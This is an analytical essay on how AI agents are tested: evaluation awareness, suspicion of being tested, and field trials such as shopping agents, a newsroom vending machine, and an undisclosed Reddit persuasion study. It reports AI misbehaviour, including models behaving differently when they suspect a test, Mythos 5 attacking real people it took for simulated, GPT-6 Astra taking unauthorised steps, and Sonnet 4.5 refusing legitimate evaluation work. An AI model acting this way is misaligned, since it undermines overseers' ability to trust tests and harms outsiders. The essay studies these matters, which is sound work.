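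Souly and colleagues tested in two ways whether models could recognize an evaluation. They showed a model two transcripts in random order and asked which was more likely to come from an evaluation. They also loaded a single session into the model's context and asked whether that session was an evaluation. On the matched tasks, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 did best in the paired comparison, scoring 62% where guessing would give 50%. Most models scored below 50%. When asked about single sessions, models labeled real sessions as evaluations about as often as they did the reruns.

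Some of this realism came from AISI's work on the simulation, which was built on the open-source tool Petri. The team had copied Claude Code's tools and its pattern of requests. In the sabotage tests, Sonnet 4.5 judged the simulation's transcripts less test-like than Petri's 74% of the time.

Every model in the comparison still judged the sabotage tests more test-like than the real sessions, often citing the high stakes and the sensitive subject. AISI attributes this mainly to the task, because the simulated environment was hard to tell from a real one on ordinary tasks. That inference is reasonable, but the design did not include sabotage tasks in real sessions. The evaluator model may be worse at simulating a secretive AI company than an ordinary coding job, in which case some of the suspicion would still come from the environment.

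Suspicion caused by the task itself does not necessarily spoil a test. Souly and colleagues argue that an agent would be just as suspicious if it met the same tasks in real use, so *s*(test) and *s*(real) in the formula would be equal. Models rarely get such tasks in real use, so nobody can check this. A real opportunity for sabotage might also arise gradually over weeks of ordinary work and look less like a test than a compact scenario does.

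AISI also counted how often models mentioned, unprompted, that they might be facing a test or an attempt at manipulation. Across all test scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% of cases without extended reasoning and 36.3% with it. The early version of Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% and 17.1%. Claude Opus 4.1 generally had lower rates than both. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a rate of zero, but AISI could not see the model's reasoning, and the model wrote less when using tools.

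The early Opus 4.5 mentioned tests about half as often as Sonnet 4.5, although in some comparisons it was two or three percentage points better at recognising the sabotage tests.

AISI found no sabotage by any of the four models. Since the models could identify these tests when asked, this is weaker evidence than it would be if they had taken the setting for real. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 also often declined to help with safety research in the simulation. These refusals are easier to trust because Sonnet 4.5 twice refused real work for the AISI team, once when asked to format text describing the test scenarios and once when asked to edit transcripts so that models would report being in real use.

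### What the 62% does and doesn't establish

All the real sessions came from Sonnet 4.5, but each model had produced the simulated sessions it judged. Opus 4.5 was therefore comparing Sonnet's work with its own, and a difference in style could have helped or misled it. Such differences may also explain why some models did worse than guessing. If a score well below 50% is not due to chance, the model can tell the two kinds of session apart but labels them the wrong way round.

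The real sessions may also have looked unusually like tests, because they came from people whose job is to test AI. An agent that has trouble telling a simulated session from real work at AISI might do better if the real work came from a bank.

The rates of unprompted suspicion depend on how the team counted. The evaluator could roll a conversation back and try again, and often did so when the agent refused or mentioned a test. For example, an agent might say it is in a test, then not mention this on the second attempt after the evaluator rolls back. The rate for that scenario is 100% if suspicion in any attempt counts, 50% if the attempts are averaged, and 0% if only the last attempt counts. The rates by type of scenario are averages over attempts. A count of last attempts partly measures how good the evaluator is at finding a version that arouses no suspicion, or one in which it misses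 the agent's suspicion.

A model's failure to tell a real session from a rerun doesn't prove that it behaves the same way in both. The model is judging a finished transcript, and while doing the task it could respond to cues that it doesn't use, or can't report, when asked. Showing equal behaviour would require comparing what the agent did in the real sessions and the reruns, for example how often it skipped a check or misreported a result. Only Sonnet 4.5 appears in both datasets, so the comparison would be fair only for that model. The recognition results don't cover GPT-5.

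### Is stated suspicion a measure of belief?

Testers often rely on a model's written reasoning to tell whether it thinks it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a new model because the model mentioned being tested so often. This method can miss cases, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

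A newer model can recognize evaluations more often than its predecessor but mention them less. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites AISI's figures for two successive versions of Claude Opus. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified evaluations in 12.5% of cases and Opus 4.6 in 45.5%, while unprompted mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. A tester who looked only at the mentions would have concluded that the newer model was less aware.

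Donnelly and colleagues call stated suspicion a lower bound for this reason. But it can also overstate how often models believe they are being tested. AISI counted any mention of a possible test, even a hypothetical one, and found that models often went on to reason confidently as if the situation were real.

Asking a model directly whether it thinks it is being tested can reveal a suspicion it hasn't mentioned. But the question also changes the model's input, so the answer may reflect a conclusion the model reached only because someone asked.

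Researchers can also look for the belief in a model's internal signals, as Heidari and colleagues did in six open-weight models. Their detector distinguished evaluation prompts from ordinary conversations better than chance in all six, but its score hardly correlated with stated suspicion on the same prompts (below 0.19 in absolute value). The models may have recognised tests without saying so, or the detector may respond to the style of test questions. At least 93.9% of responses also showed no stated suspicion, which left little for the detector to predict.

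To check such detectors, Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to print a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it took a prompt for an evaluation, and to stop discussing evaluations in its reasoning. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, the model printed the sign in 99.7% of answers but remarked that the question looked like a test in only 17.0%. The team then tried three families of detection methods that had no access to the sign's meaning, and none reliably predicted when the sign would appear.

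The sign is a limited guide to what a model believes, and a poor one for agents. On two benchmarks in which models act as agents, it appeared in only 6.3% and 0.4% of answers, even when the instructions stated that this was an evaluation. The model either ignored that statement or did not apply its training to agent tasks.

The best reply to the objection is to compare behavior without measuring belief. A tester can randomly add or remove a cue and compare the agent's behavior across all cases, whether or not it mentions the cue, much like the intention-to-treat analysis in *Selling in the Wild*. This measures the cue's effect, which may be all the tester needs, but it doesn't show that the cue worked by changing whether the agent believed it was being tested.

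### A correlation in robot control

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) compared how models behaved in simulated robot control when they said they suspected a test and when they did not. Six models received harmless-sounding instructions in scenes with a hidden hazard. In one scene, a colleague asks the robot to mix a buffer solution from two bottles that actually contain bleach and hydrochloric acid. The same eleven tasks appeared in six settings, ranging from a chat question about an imagined robot to control of a simulated arm. Across all models, the share of episodes with a hazardous action rose from 14% in chat to 47% with the arm.

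DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of episodes where its reasoning suggested it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. The other two open-weight models also acted unsafely less often when they appeared to suspect a test. If suspicion makes these models more careful, simulated tests underestimate how often they would cause harm in real use, as Alt points out.

But suspicion was not randomly assigned, and it was more common in the safer settings. Among models with visible reasoning, it appeared in 19% of single question-and-answer episodes and 6% of episodes where the model controlled the robot step by step. DeepSeek's unsafe rate was 2% in chat and 80% with the simulated arm. If the 24% and 39% figures pool all the settings, as they appear to, this difference between settings could alone create most of the gap.

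The following example uses the study's episode count for each model and the two suspicion rates above. The unsafe rates are invented, and suspicion has no effect on them.

| Setting | Episodes | Suspicion | Unsafe, with or without suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 440 | 19% | 20% |
| Step-by-step control | 220 | 6% | 70% |

Pooling the two rows gives an unsafe rate of 27% with suspicion and 38% without it. This 11-point gap is close to the published one, even though suspicion makes no difference within either setting. Comparing episodes within the same task and setting would remove this source of error.

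Even then, suspicion and safe behavior could share a cause. A conspicuous hazard may make a model both suspect a test and decline the request. Early versions of the benchmark presented the hazard at once, and models often suspected a test, so Alt put one or two harmless tasks first. Longer reasoning could also lead to both a remark about tests and a safer choice.

Agents that suspected a test did not always act cautiously. In one episode, DeepSeek wrote in its reasoning that the environment was a simulated evaluation and that the expected action was probably to mix the chemicals, and it decided to mix them.

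Alt could make this comparison only for some models, because the summaries of Claude Fable 5.2's reasoning contained no sign of suspicion and the GPT models rarely returned any reasoning. Two automated classifiers largely agreed on which episodes contained suspicion, so the count of remarks is fairly dependable, though this agreement doesn't show how well the remarks measure belief.

### Varying features of the environment

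In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues at AISI (2026) report a much larger experiment. They randomised twelve features of the situation independently in eleven simulated workplaces and collected 628,653 samples from 23 models. The features included a conflict between the AI's goals and those of the people around it, a threat to replace the AI, and a hint that people would review its actions. In one workplace, an assistant that sorts messages for a chief executive could hide a recommendation that it be discontinued.

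The study measured effects as odds ratios. Doubling the odds raises a rate from 5% to almost 10%, or from 33% to 50%. The largest effects on misconduct came from giving the AI a goal, creating a conflict of goals, and instructing it to act independently or to avoid misaligned actions. Hinting at human review had only a small and inconsistent effect, as did changing whether the misconduct would achieve anything. These results count against the idea that the models were carefully weighing the chance of getting caught, although the hints were often subtle and the models may have missed them.

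Published safety tests often use a particular label for the model's private reasoning. Using that label slightly changed the behavior of the most capable group of models, which is consistent with a suspicion among researchers that models have learned to associate the label with testing.

Järviniemi and colleagues also measured how the features changed stated suspicion in three Claude 4.5 models, whose reasoning was visible. Goal conflicts and threats at most roughly doubled the odds of stated suspicion. The team had expected larger effects from features that the scenarios discussed at length. They had also expected human review and the effectiveness of misconduct to matter less than conflicts and threats, but the effects were about equally large. A tester therefore can't easily guess which details will make a scenario look staged.

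Random assignment establishes that these effects are causal, but it doesn't isolate the effect of suspicion on conduct. A conflict of goals can give a model a reason to misbehave and also make the scenario look like a test. If misconduct rises, suspicion may have added to the increase or kept it from being larger. The team also adjusted the scenarios until misconduct occurred often enough to study, so the results may not carry over to ordinary workplaces.

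### Experiments that change the belief

The most direct experiment is to tell a model that it is being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026), which examines whether models' own values silently shape their answers, added a note to each prompt saying that it was an evaluation of the model's behaviour. The models then voiced more suspicion of a test, and the measured bias fell sharply. *Value Leakage* argues that the note should have changed little if the models had already assumed a test without saying so. But the note also revealed that the testers were interested in behaviour, which may be enough to make a model more careful.

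*ScamWorld* (2026) exposes web agents to simulated fraud. Telling the agents that the payments were real had little effect, with reported changes of −0.01 and +0.02. The agents may not have believed it, or they may have acted the same way whatever they believed.

Other experiments insert text into the model's reasoning suggesting that it is being tested. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026), Qwen3-32B refused fewer requests when the text suggested a test of its capabilities than when it suggested a test of its safety. The experiment compared only these two suspicions, so it does not show how either differs from ordinary use. According to Donnelly and colleagues, one team found that adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, while another found at most small effects in open-weight models. A weakness of inserting text is that models can detect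 it at above-chance rates, as *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports.

A third kind of experiment, called steering, changes a model's internal signals while it runs. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from recognising tests, the model in some cases became more likely to take misaligned actions. This suggests that believing it is being tested restrains the model, although the signals that researchers associate with tests may also drive refusal directly, so suppressing them could change the model's behaviour without changing any belief.

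Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, found that some internal units linked to stated suspicion of a test also contribute directly to refusal in the open-weight model QwQ-32B. They identified the 5,000 units whose activity differed most between sentences about being tested and other sentences, then fixed each unit at its usual level for the other sentences. Stated suspicion almost vanished. Refusals also fell, even in responses that had never mentioned a test, and the loss of stated suspicion explained only 4% to 10% of that fall. When the team left the units' direct contribution to refusal intact, about half of the lost refusals returned. The rest of the fall could be due to a loss of unspoken suspicion, but the experiment doesn't prove this.

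### A test or a world without consequences?

An agent that takes its situation for a test may believe that someone is grading its conduct, or that nobody in its environment is real. These beliefs may have opposite effects on its behavior. The first gives it a reason to behave well, while the second may lead it to conclude that its actions can't hurt anyone.

The second belief became a practical concern in July 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during an AISI cybersecurity evaluation. They had nothing to do with the exercise, but the model described them in its reasoning as simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether this belief explained the attack. They took the summary of earlier work that the agent was working from, inserted up to 16 pieces of evidence that the target was a real outsider,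 and let the agent continue in a simulation. They also questioned the model directly, using the same edited summaries.

After about four additions, the model answered more than half the time that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but with all 16 additions it still attacked in every run. When the team also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs, or 12% (95% interval roughly 4% to 30%).

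If the answers reflect what the model believed while working, the belief had no visible effect on its behaviour. But the model may reach a different conclusion during a task than when someone asks, which would be another reason not to treat its answers as a measure of belief. It may also have noticed that the continuation was simulated. The team left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study because it recognised simulations too often, so the near-chance results of the earlier case study may not hold for newer models.

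Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, made no attacks. Having read its reasoning, Järviniemi and colleagues suspect this was partly because it more often considered that it might be in an alignment test. If so, the first belief would make the model look safer than it is.

A test can also overstate misbehaviour if the agent knows it is being tested, and AISI suspects this happened with GPT-6 Astra. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) tested the model in simulated cybersecurity exercises with OpenAI's safeguards switched off. It took the most serious unauthorised step in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The team thinks awareness of the simulation may explain some of this misbehaviour, although the model's reasoning sometimes described the people involved as real.

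The test's automated replies may also have affected the result without making Astra suspect a test. In the ten scenarios that had most often produced misconduct in early trials, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. The software always told it to proceed using its best judgement, whereas a human operator could have refused. Astra treated this reply as approval in 44% of runs. In the same scenarios, adding a sentence stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope cut the number of runs with an attack from 26 of 50 to 4 of 49.

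## How do people, websites and institutions react to an agent under test?

In a live setting, an agent deals with banks, retailers and people who make their own decisions, sometimes in response to the test. In a simulation, by contrast, software can give the same reply every time the agent asks for permission.

### A shopping test at Black Friday

Around Black Friday 2026, the advertising agency Dentsu gave a credit card to two consumer agents, Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dot, and had them shop at Walmart, Target, Best Buy and Amazon. According to Marketing Brew's *What happened when an agency gave AI agents access to a credit*, each agent had to make 12 purchases of toys, running gear and kitchen appliances under a price cap. Anthropic's Claude wrote the brief, monitored progress and acted as judge. The agents placed 22 orders totaling $1,845.64. Dot earned a B+ and Muse a B−.

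The bank flagged four payments as possible fraud, and staff cleared them by hand so the test could continue. One retailer blocked all 158 of the agents' requests, and another let through only three of nearly 150.

The results of such a test could reflect the agents, the retailers or the help from staff. If the four flagged payments belonged to separate orders, the agents completed 22 orders, 18 of them without help. Whether to count the other four depends on what would happen in ordinary use. Shoppers may have to confirm a payment on their phone anyway, so an order that needed only that can count as completed. But if an employee contacted the bank to keep the study going, counting the order could overstate the agents' success, because some shoppers would have given up.

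The flags may not have been a reaction to AI, because a bank might also be suspicious of a person who placed 22 orders in such a short time. Forestell (2025) does write in *From bot to buyer* that agents' payments often match the patterns that older fraud systems are set to block, but he is a senior executive at Visa, which sells a remedy. To isolate the effect of using an agent, Dentsu would have needed people to place similar orders with similar cards. Even if the bank had flagged none of 22 human orders, a difference of four to zero could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.11).

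The 158 blocked requests may reflect a single decision, which would make the sample smaller than it looks. If a retailer's software rejects every visitor it identifies as an agent, another request to that retailer adds no information about how other retailers behave.

Access rules may also have affected the grades. Amazon had blocked Muse in September, according to NDTV Profit's *Black Friday’s AI Paradox*, though Digiday's *The case for and against brands blocking AI agents* mentions reports that Amazon was reconsidering. Walmart planned to admit Muse under an agreement with Meta. Marketing Brew does not break down the blocked requests by agent. If retailers turned Muse away more often than Dot, part of the difference between B− and B+ is due to the retailers' commercial policies.

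### Counting tasks that a website blocks

Benchmarks that send agents to live websites have the same difficulty. In one *ClawBench* (2026) example, an agent was supposed to apply for a rental on the property site Zillow but met a check meant to stop automated visitors. It recognised the check, failed to get past it, tried another site and eventually stopped. The judge marked the task as failed. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) reports that evaluations of two other agents also counted such checks as failures, while some evaluations did not report them.

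This choice can reverse a ranking, as an invented example shows:

| | Agent P | Agent Q |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks attempted | 100 | 100 |
| Tasks blocked by the website | 40 | 10 |
| Tasks completed | 45 | 54 |
| Success rate, counting blocks as failures | 45% | 54% |
| Success rate, leaving out blocked tasks | 75% | 60% |

Someone choosing an agent to use today would want the first success rate. The second is closer to a measure of skill, but it gives P an unfair advantage if the sites that block P are also harder to use. Comparing the agents only on sites that admit both would remove that advantage, but the result would apply only to those sites.

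Moving from a simulation to the live web may also change the tasks. In *WebChoreArena* (2025), GPT-5 completed 48.3% of simulated tasks but only 31.4% (22 of 70) of tasks on real websites. Many of the real sites blocked agents, but the two sets of tasks also differed, so it is unclear from the paper's figures how much of the drop came from blocking.

de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026), in *Get In, Decide, Prove*, reverse the usual design by fixing the agent's task and varying the merchant. They point out that a failure on a live site mixes what the agent could not do with what the site did not allow or state. Their two automated visitors openly identified themselves on 555 sites belonging to clients of two payment processors. Neither visitor could read the home page on 105 of the sites (18.9%), including 29% of the retail sites and 43% of the 35 travel sites.

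Access to a website was often not enough to determine the full price. In a separate assessment of 330 online stores, the full price could be determined at only 18. A resort in the study's pilot listed a nightly rate that included a mandatory charge but did not mention tax, so even a perfect agent could not tell whether a stay would fit the customer's budget. In two cases, Dentsu's agents encountered a final price that differed from the one on the page.

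The percentages describe the clients of two processors, not online shops in general, and apply to automated visitors that announce themselves. The study reports results separately for an agent inside a person's ordinary browser, since a site may treat that agent differently. Even an agent that doesn't announce itself may be recognisable. Loosemore (2026), in *User research with AI Agents to disprove a hypothesis*, reports that his small website can detect personal agents with reasonable reliability. Testers therefore have to report how the agent identified itself, just as they report which model it ran on.

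Visa's live agent purchases in Europe, by contrast, took place at merchants that had agreed to take part. The Paypers' *Visa expands agentic commerce access in Europe* describes tools that let those merchants recognise verified agents and a login method that ties each payment to a known customer. These purchases show that the system can work when everyone cooperates, but not how often an agent could complete a purchase at other merchants. That rate could change quickly, because a group of banks has proposed requiring disclosure whenever an AI agent takes part in a transaction, according to The Straits Times' *AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks, banks warn*.

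Asking the agents what got in their way is a poor substitute for recording what happened. Daniel Knauf, a chief technology officer at Dentsu, asked both agents what retailers should change, and both recommended clearer policies and prices. Loosemore asked several agents about a proposed government directory for people moving house, and all their responses were strongly in favor. But when he tested them on eight invented house moves, they did well enough without it.

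### A simulated customer

Visa's shopping benchmark avoided any reaction from retailers and banks. It tested 22 models on 15 shopping scenarios, with three attempts at each, and did not include checkout or payment. The customer was also an AI agent, which had a list of needs but volunteered only some of them (Roberts, 2026, *Visa tested AI shopping agents*). A model passed if it discovered every need and then decided correctly whether to buy.

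In Visa's test, the models passed 57.2% of attempts. This figure can't be compared with Dentsu's 22 orders, because Visa measured how well a model questions a simulated customer and chooses a product, and no bank or retailer could interrupt. One advantage of this design is that every model faced the same scenarios, so a retailer's access policy could not affect the ranking.

The simulated customer may still have influenced the results. The five models that uncovered the most hidden needs passed 70.2% of attempts, compared with 44.4% for the five that uncovered the fewest. Part of this gap comes from the scoring rule, which fails any model that misses a requirement. A real customer might also lose patience with a model that asks many questions. During Dentsu's week of shopping, Dot sent Knauf more than 100 messages, which he called "a lot of nagging".

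Visa also reports that models passed all three attempts at a scenario only 34.2% of the time, and presents this as evidence of inconsistency. If every attempt had an independent 57.2% chance of success, all three would succeed 18.7% of the time (0.572³). The models were more consistent than that, presumably because some scenarios were easier and some models were better.

### Customers who set out to trick the agent

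Customers can treat a test as a game. In November 2025, *The Wall Street Journal* let an agent called Claudius run a vending machine in its newsroom. Anthropic had already tried the set-up in its offices with Andon Labs, a company that develops businesses run by agents. Claudius ordered stock, set prices and talked to customers on Slack, while the reporter Joanna Stern stocked the machine. She described the test in an article that To Vima carried.

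At first only a handful of colleagues had access to the channel, and Claudius kept strictly to its rules. Then the channel opened to nearly 70 journalists. One of them spent more than 140 messages persuading Claudius to hold a free-for-all, and another cited an invented company rule to make it stop charging. Claudius gave away a PlayStation 5 and other stock, and was soon more than $1,000 in the red. A second version, with a newer model and a supervising agent, resisted such persuasion until a reporter produced fake records of a board meeting.

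Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius may have lost track of its goals as its context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once, filled up. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs told Fortune (2026) that the AI is very good at a single task but gets overwhelmed by a hundred requests at once. Both explanations are plausible, but the larger crowd alone could have caused the problems.

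If each customer who tries to trick the agent has a 1% chance of success, independently of the others, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 5% with five such customers and about 51% with 70. The agent is equally easy to trick in both cases. A single success can also change what everyone pays, because a price of zero applies to every customer. The average loss per customer would therefore be a poor predictor of the machine's losses with a different number of customers.

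The newsroom was meant to be a hostile setting. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the company brought in the reporters because its own staff, after many months, had slowed down in their attempts to trick the agent. The reporters' success shows what determined people can achieve, but it can't be used to estimate losses in an office where most people only want to buy a snack. Participants may also be friendlier than ordinary users, as Project Deal's volunteers may have been, since they were trading with their own colleagues.

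Declining interest also makes it harder to compare Anthropic's results over time. In the second phase at its own offices, weeks with losses largely disappeared. Anthropic credits better tools and instructions, but acknowledges that colleagues had also begun to tire of pressing for deals, which helped. After Claudius got a supervising agent, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, while refunds tripled and store credits doubled. No comparable shop stayed unchanged over the same weeks, so these figures can't show how much of the change came from the supervisor rather than from other upgrades or customers losing interest.

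In the newsroom, practice may have made the second version of the agent look worse, because the reporters had already spent a week learning how to manipulate the first. A fair comparison would have given each version to a separate group of people with no previous experience.

A staged test can also end up in data about ordinary use. The AI Incident Database's *Andon Labs* page lists the newsroom losses as an incident. Anyone using such records to estimate how often agents cause harm therefore needs to separate tests from normal deployments.

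### Job applicants who may not have known

Andon Labs also put an agent called Luna in charge of a gift shop in San Francisco, with a budget of $100,000. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired two people. Some applicants did not realise they were speaking with an AI, according to The News International's *Study reveals AI retail agent runs $100k shop in San Francisco*. The article cites Business Insider for this claim and does not say how many applicants were unaware.

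Unlike the reporters, the applicants were looking for work and could miss out on a job because an experimental system misjudged them. If they took Luna for a person, they probably behaved much as they would in an ordinary interview, but they had no chance to decide whether to take part in the test.

If applicants had been told about the AI, some might have withdrawn, and those who stayed might have answered differently. Whether this would have made the results less useful depends on how employers will use such agents. If employers have to tell applicants about the AI in normal use, a test without disclosure measures a situation that should not arise.

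### How much does being observed change behaviour?

Reactivity can also occur when nobody wants to trick the agent. It is often called the Hawthorne effect, after a factory near Chicago where researchers varied the lighting in the 1920s. In the popular account, output rose after every change, even when researchers dimmed the lights, because workers responded to the attention.

Levitt and List recovered the original data for *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?* (2011) and found no such pattern. The original experimenters had changed the lighting on Sundays, when the factory was closed. Output was higher on the Monday after a change than on the Saturday before, but it also rose on Mondays in weeks without a change. For example, if output rose by 10 units after a change and by 9 units in other weeks, the change could explain only one unit. Levitt and List did find hints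 of a subtler effect, as output seemed to respond more to artificial changes in light than to natural ones.

Better evidence comes from studies designed to measure the Hawthorne effect. *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* (McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne, 2014) covers 19 such studies, nearly all from health research. Most found that taking part in research had some effect, but the studies differed too much to establish how large such effects are or when they occur.

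People can change their behaviour a lot when they know they are being observed. Srigley and colleagues (2014) used electronic counters on hospital soap and sanitiser dispensers, and found that staff used them about three times as often when an auditor was in view. The staff knew what the auditor wanted to see, and washing their hands was easy. By the same logic, being observed may affect customers' manners more than their spending, since few people would buy an expensive jacket to please a researcher.

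### Undisclosed AI comments on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich avoided this kind of reactivity by not telling anyone about the test. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they used accounts that passed as human to post more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit community where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. Posters can award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind.

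The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the model saw only the post. In the personalised condition, it also received guesses about the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had made from the poster's history. In the third condition, the comments came from a model trained on earlier comments that had won deltas.

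The researchers' draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), reports that about 17% of generic comments, 18% of personalised ones and 9% of those in the third condition earned a delta, compared with about 3% of human comments.

The three AI conditions were randomly assigned, so they can be compared with one another, and that comparison suggests that personalisation added very little. The comparison with humans is weaker, because people choose which posts to answer and may write a quick remark rather than a full argument. The AI accounts also invented experiences, and one claimed to be a survivor of rape. The claimed result, that AI was three to six times as persuasive as people, therefore reflects the choice of posts and the use of false identities as well as the quality of the arguments. Researchers checked each comment before posting it, so the results do not come from an unsupervised agent.

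The rules of r/changemyview prohibited undisclosed AI comments, and its moderators learned of the experiment only after it had ended. They objected that nobody had consented and that the researchers had used false identities to manipulate people on painful subjects. They also argued that the experiment was unnecessary, since OpenAI had studied persuasion using existing threads from the community. They complained to the university and asked it to prevent publication.

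The researchers replied that people had to be unaware for the test to be realistic, that they had screened the comments for harm, and that the findings could help protect the public from malicious uses of AI. The university's ethics committee had advised them beforehand to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules. The university later issued a warning to the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

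The researchers were right that labelling every comment as AI would have changed what they were measuring. But this does not justify the invented trauma, which was unnecessary for testing persuasive arguments. They could also have asked the moderators to recruit members who agreed that some replies over the next few months might come from an AI. Volunteers might have become more suspicious of every reply, but they would have consented without knowing which replies were part of the test.

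### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires consent for some real-world tests. Article 60 covers providers who test the high-risk AI systems listed in Annex III, such as AI for recruitment or for assessing creditworthiness, outside a regulatory sandbox. A regulatory sandbox is a testing programme supervised by public authorities.

Luna's interviews would probably be in scope if the shop were in the EU. The newsroom vending machine and Dentsu's shopping agents generally would not be. The Zurich experiment most likely would not be either, because the Act exempts systems used solely for scientific research, and persuading people on a discussion site is not in itself a listed use.

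For tests within its scope, Article 60 requires the provider, among other things, to:

- submit a plan to the national market surveillance authority and obtain its approval, which in some countries follows automatically after 30 days without an answer;
- register the test;
- finish within six months, with one possible extension of six more;
- protect people who are vulnerable because of their age or a disability;
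- have qualified people oversee the test;
- make sure that the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions can be reversed and disregarded;
- report serious incidents, and suspend or end the test if it cannot immediately reduce the harm.

Article 61 requires informed consent before a person takes part. The provider must explain the purpose, conditions and expected duration of the test, the right to refuse or withdraw, and how to ask for a decision to be reversed. Law enforcement tests are exempt if asking for consent would make the test impossible. In that case, the test must not harm the people involved, and the provider must delete their personal data afterwards.

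Under these rules, a company in the EU could not secretly test an AI interviewer on real applicants, so its results would describe people who knew about the test and agreed to it. Applicants who distrust AI might refuse, leaving a group more trusting of AI than the applicants an employer would meet in normal use. The company could at least report how many people refused.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending Article 60 to high-risk AI in regulated products, such as toys, while leaving the consent rules in Article 61 unchanged. The 2026 amendments to the Act began with this proposal, but the adopted text may not include the extension, so anyone planning to test such a product would need to check.

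### What must a tester be able to undo?

Asking for consent doesn't protect outsiders, because testers may not know in advance whom the agent will affect. In July 2026, the UK's AISI ran agents with access to the live internet and recorded 19 actions that the testers had not authorised. These occurred in 10 of 122 runs, or 8% (95% interval roughly 4% to 14%). The share of runs measures frequency better than the number of actions, since several actions in one run may follow from the same mistake.

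At that rate, a tester who made only ten similar runs would have a 57% chance of at least one unsanctioned action. Keeping a test small therefore limits the number of people affected but doesn't make it safe. Mythos 5's attempt to attack real people, also during an AISI evaluation that month, shows how serious the consequences for uninvolved people could be.

Some consequences are much easier to reverse than others:

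| Action by the agent | What the tester can do | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Buys something | Return it | The shop's costs, or a missed sale |
| Posts a comment | Delete it | Its effect on people who read it |
| Rejects a job applicant | Offer another interview | The applicant may have lost time or income |
| Enters someone's computer system | Stop the agent and tell the owner | Copied data, and the cost of investigating |

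The newsroom returned the PlayStation but kept the live fish that Claudius had ordered. To avoid such problems, *CAP* (2026), a benchmark that runs on live websites, excludes tasks with strong side effects, such as making real purchases and sending emails.

A tester who includes such tasks should be able to stop the agent at any point, know everything it has done, and contact the people affected. For actions that can't be reversed, the safest option is to intercept the agent's final step and record what it tried to do. In a shopping test, this would record the attempted purchase without charging a card or shipping anything. But the bank would have no payment to flag, so the test would miss one of the reactions that Dentsu's staff had to deal with by hand.

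## Can replaying real work avoid disturbing the setting?

A tester can avoid reactions from customers, banks and websites by giving a new model records of past work and having it redo part of that work. In a replay, the customers have already left, so the test can't annoy them and they can't treat it as a game. But nobody responds to what the new model does, so a replay is not a field test, although it uses real requests that a benchmark designer might never have thought of.

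### How deployment simulation works

OpenAI uses replay to forecast how often a new model will misbehave after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method in five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the old model and cut each one off after a user message.
2. Give the new model the conversation up to that point and let it write the next reply.
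3. Search the new replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Fix the grading instructions for each kind, and let an automated grader estimate how often it occurs.
5. After release, apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Suppose a customer asked the clothing shop's old agent whether a jacket was waterproof, got an answer, and then asked about delivery by Friday. The tester keeps both questions and the first answer, deletes the rest, and lets the new model reply. If 30 of 100,000 such replies contain a made-up delivery date, the tester forecasts the same rate for real use.

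For a single reply, replay avoids the fundamental problem of causal inference because the tester can give the same conversation to both the old model and the new one, which is impossible with a live customer.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with three earlier reasoning models, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. For GPT-5.4, the team forecast 20 kinds of behaviour, from sexual content to lying about a tool's results. They left out business customers, coding agents, conversations with attachments and users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data, so the results cover only part of OpenAI's traffic.

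### Did the forecasts beat simpler ones?

One baseline was a set of challenging prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, covering nine kinds of disallowed content. In 13 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of these (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%).

Three of the prompts' six wrong predictions concern extremist content. No model failed any of the prompts on that topic, so the prompts predicted no change, which counted as an error. Excluding these three, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the prompts in 7 of 10, so the simulation still did better, but by only two cases.

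Predicting whether a rate will rise or fall is also easier than predicting the rate itself, because the method compares two simulated rates. The simulation underestimated the rate of hateful content for both GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but correctly predicted an increase from one to the other. The simulated rate rose from 14.3 to 25.1 per 100,000 replies, while the real rate rose from 17.8 to 39.0.

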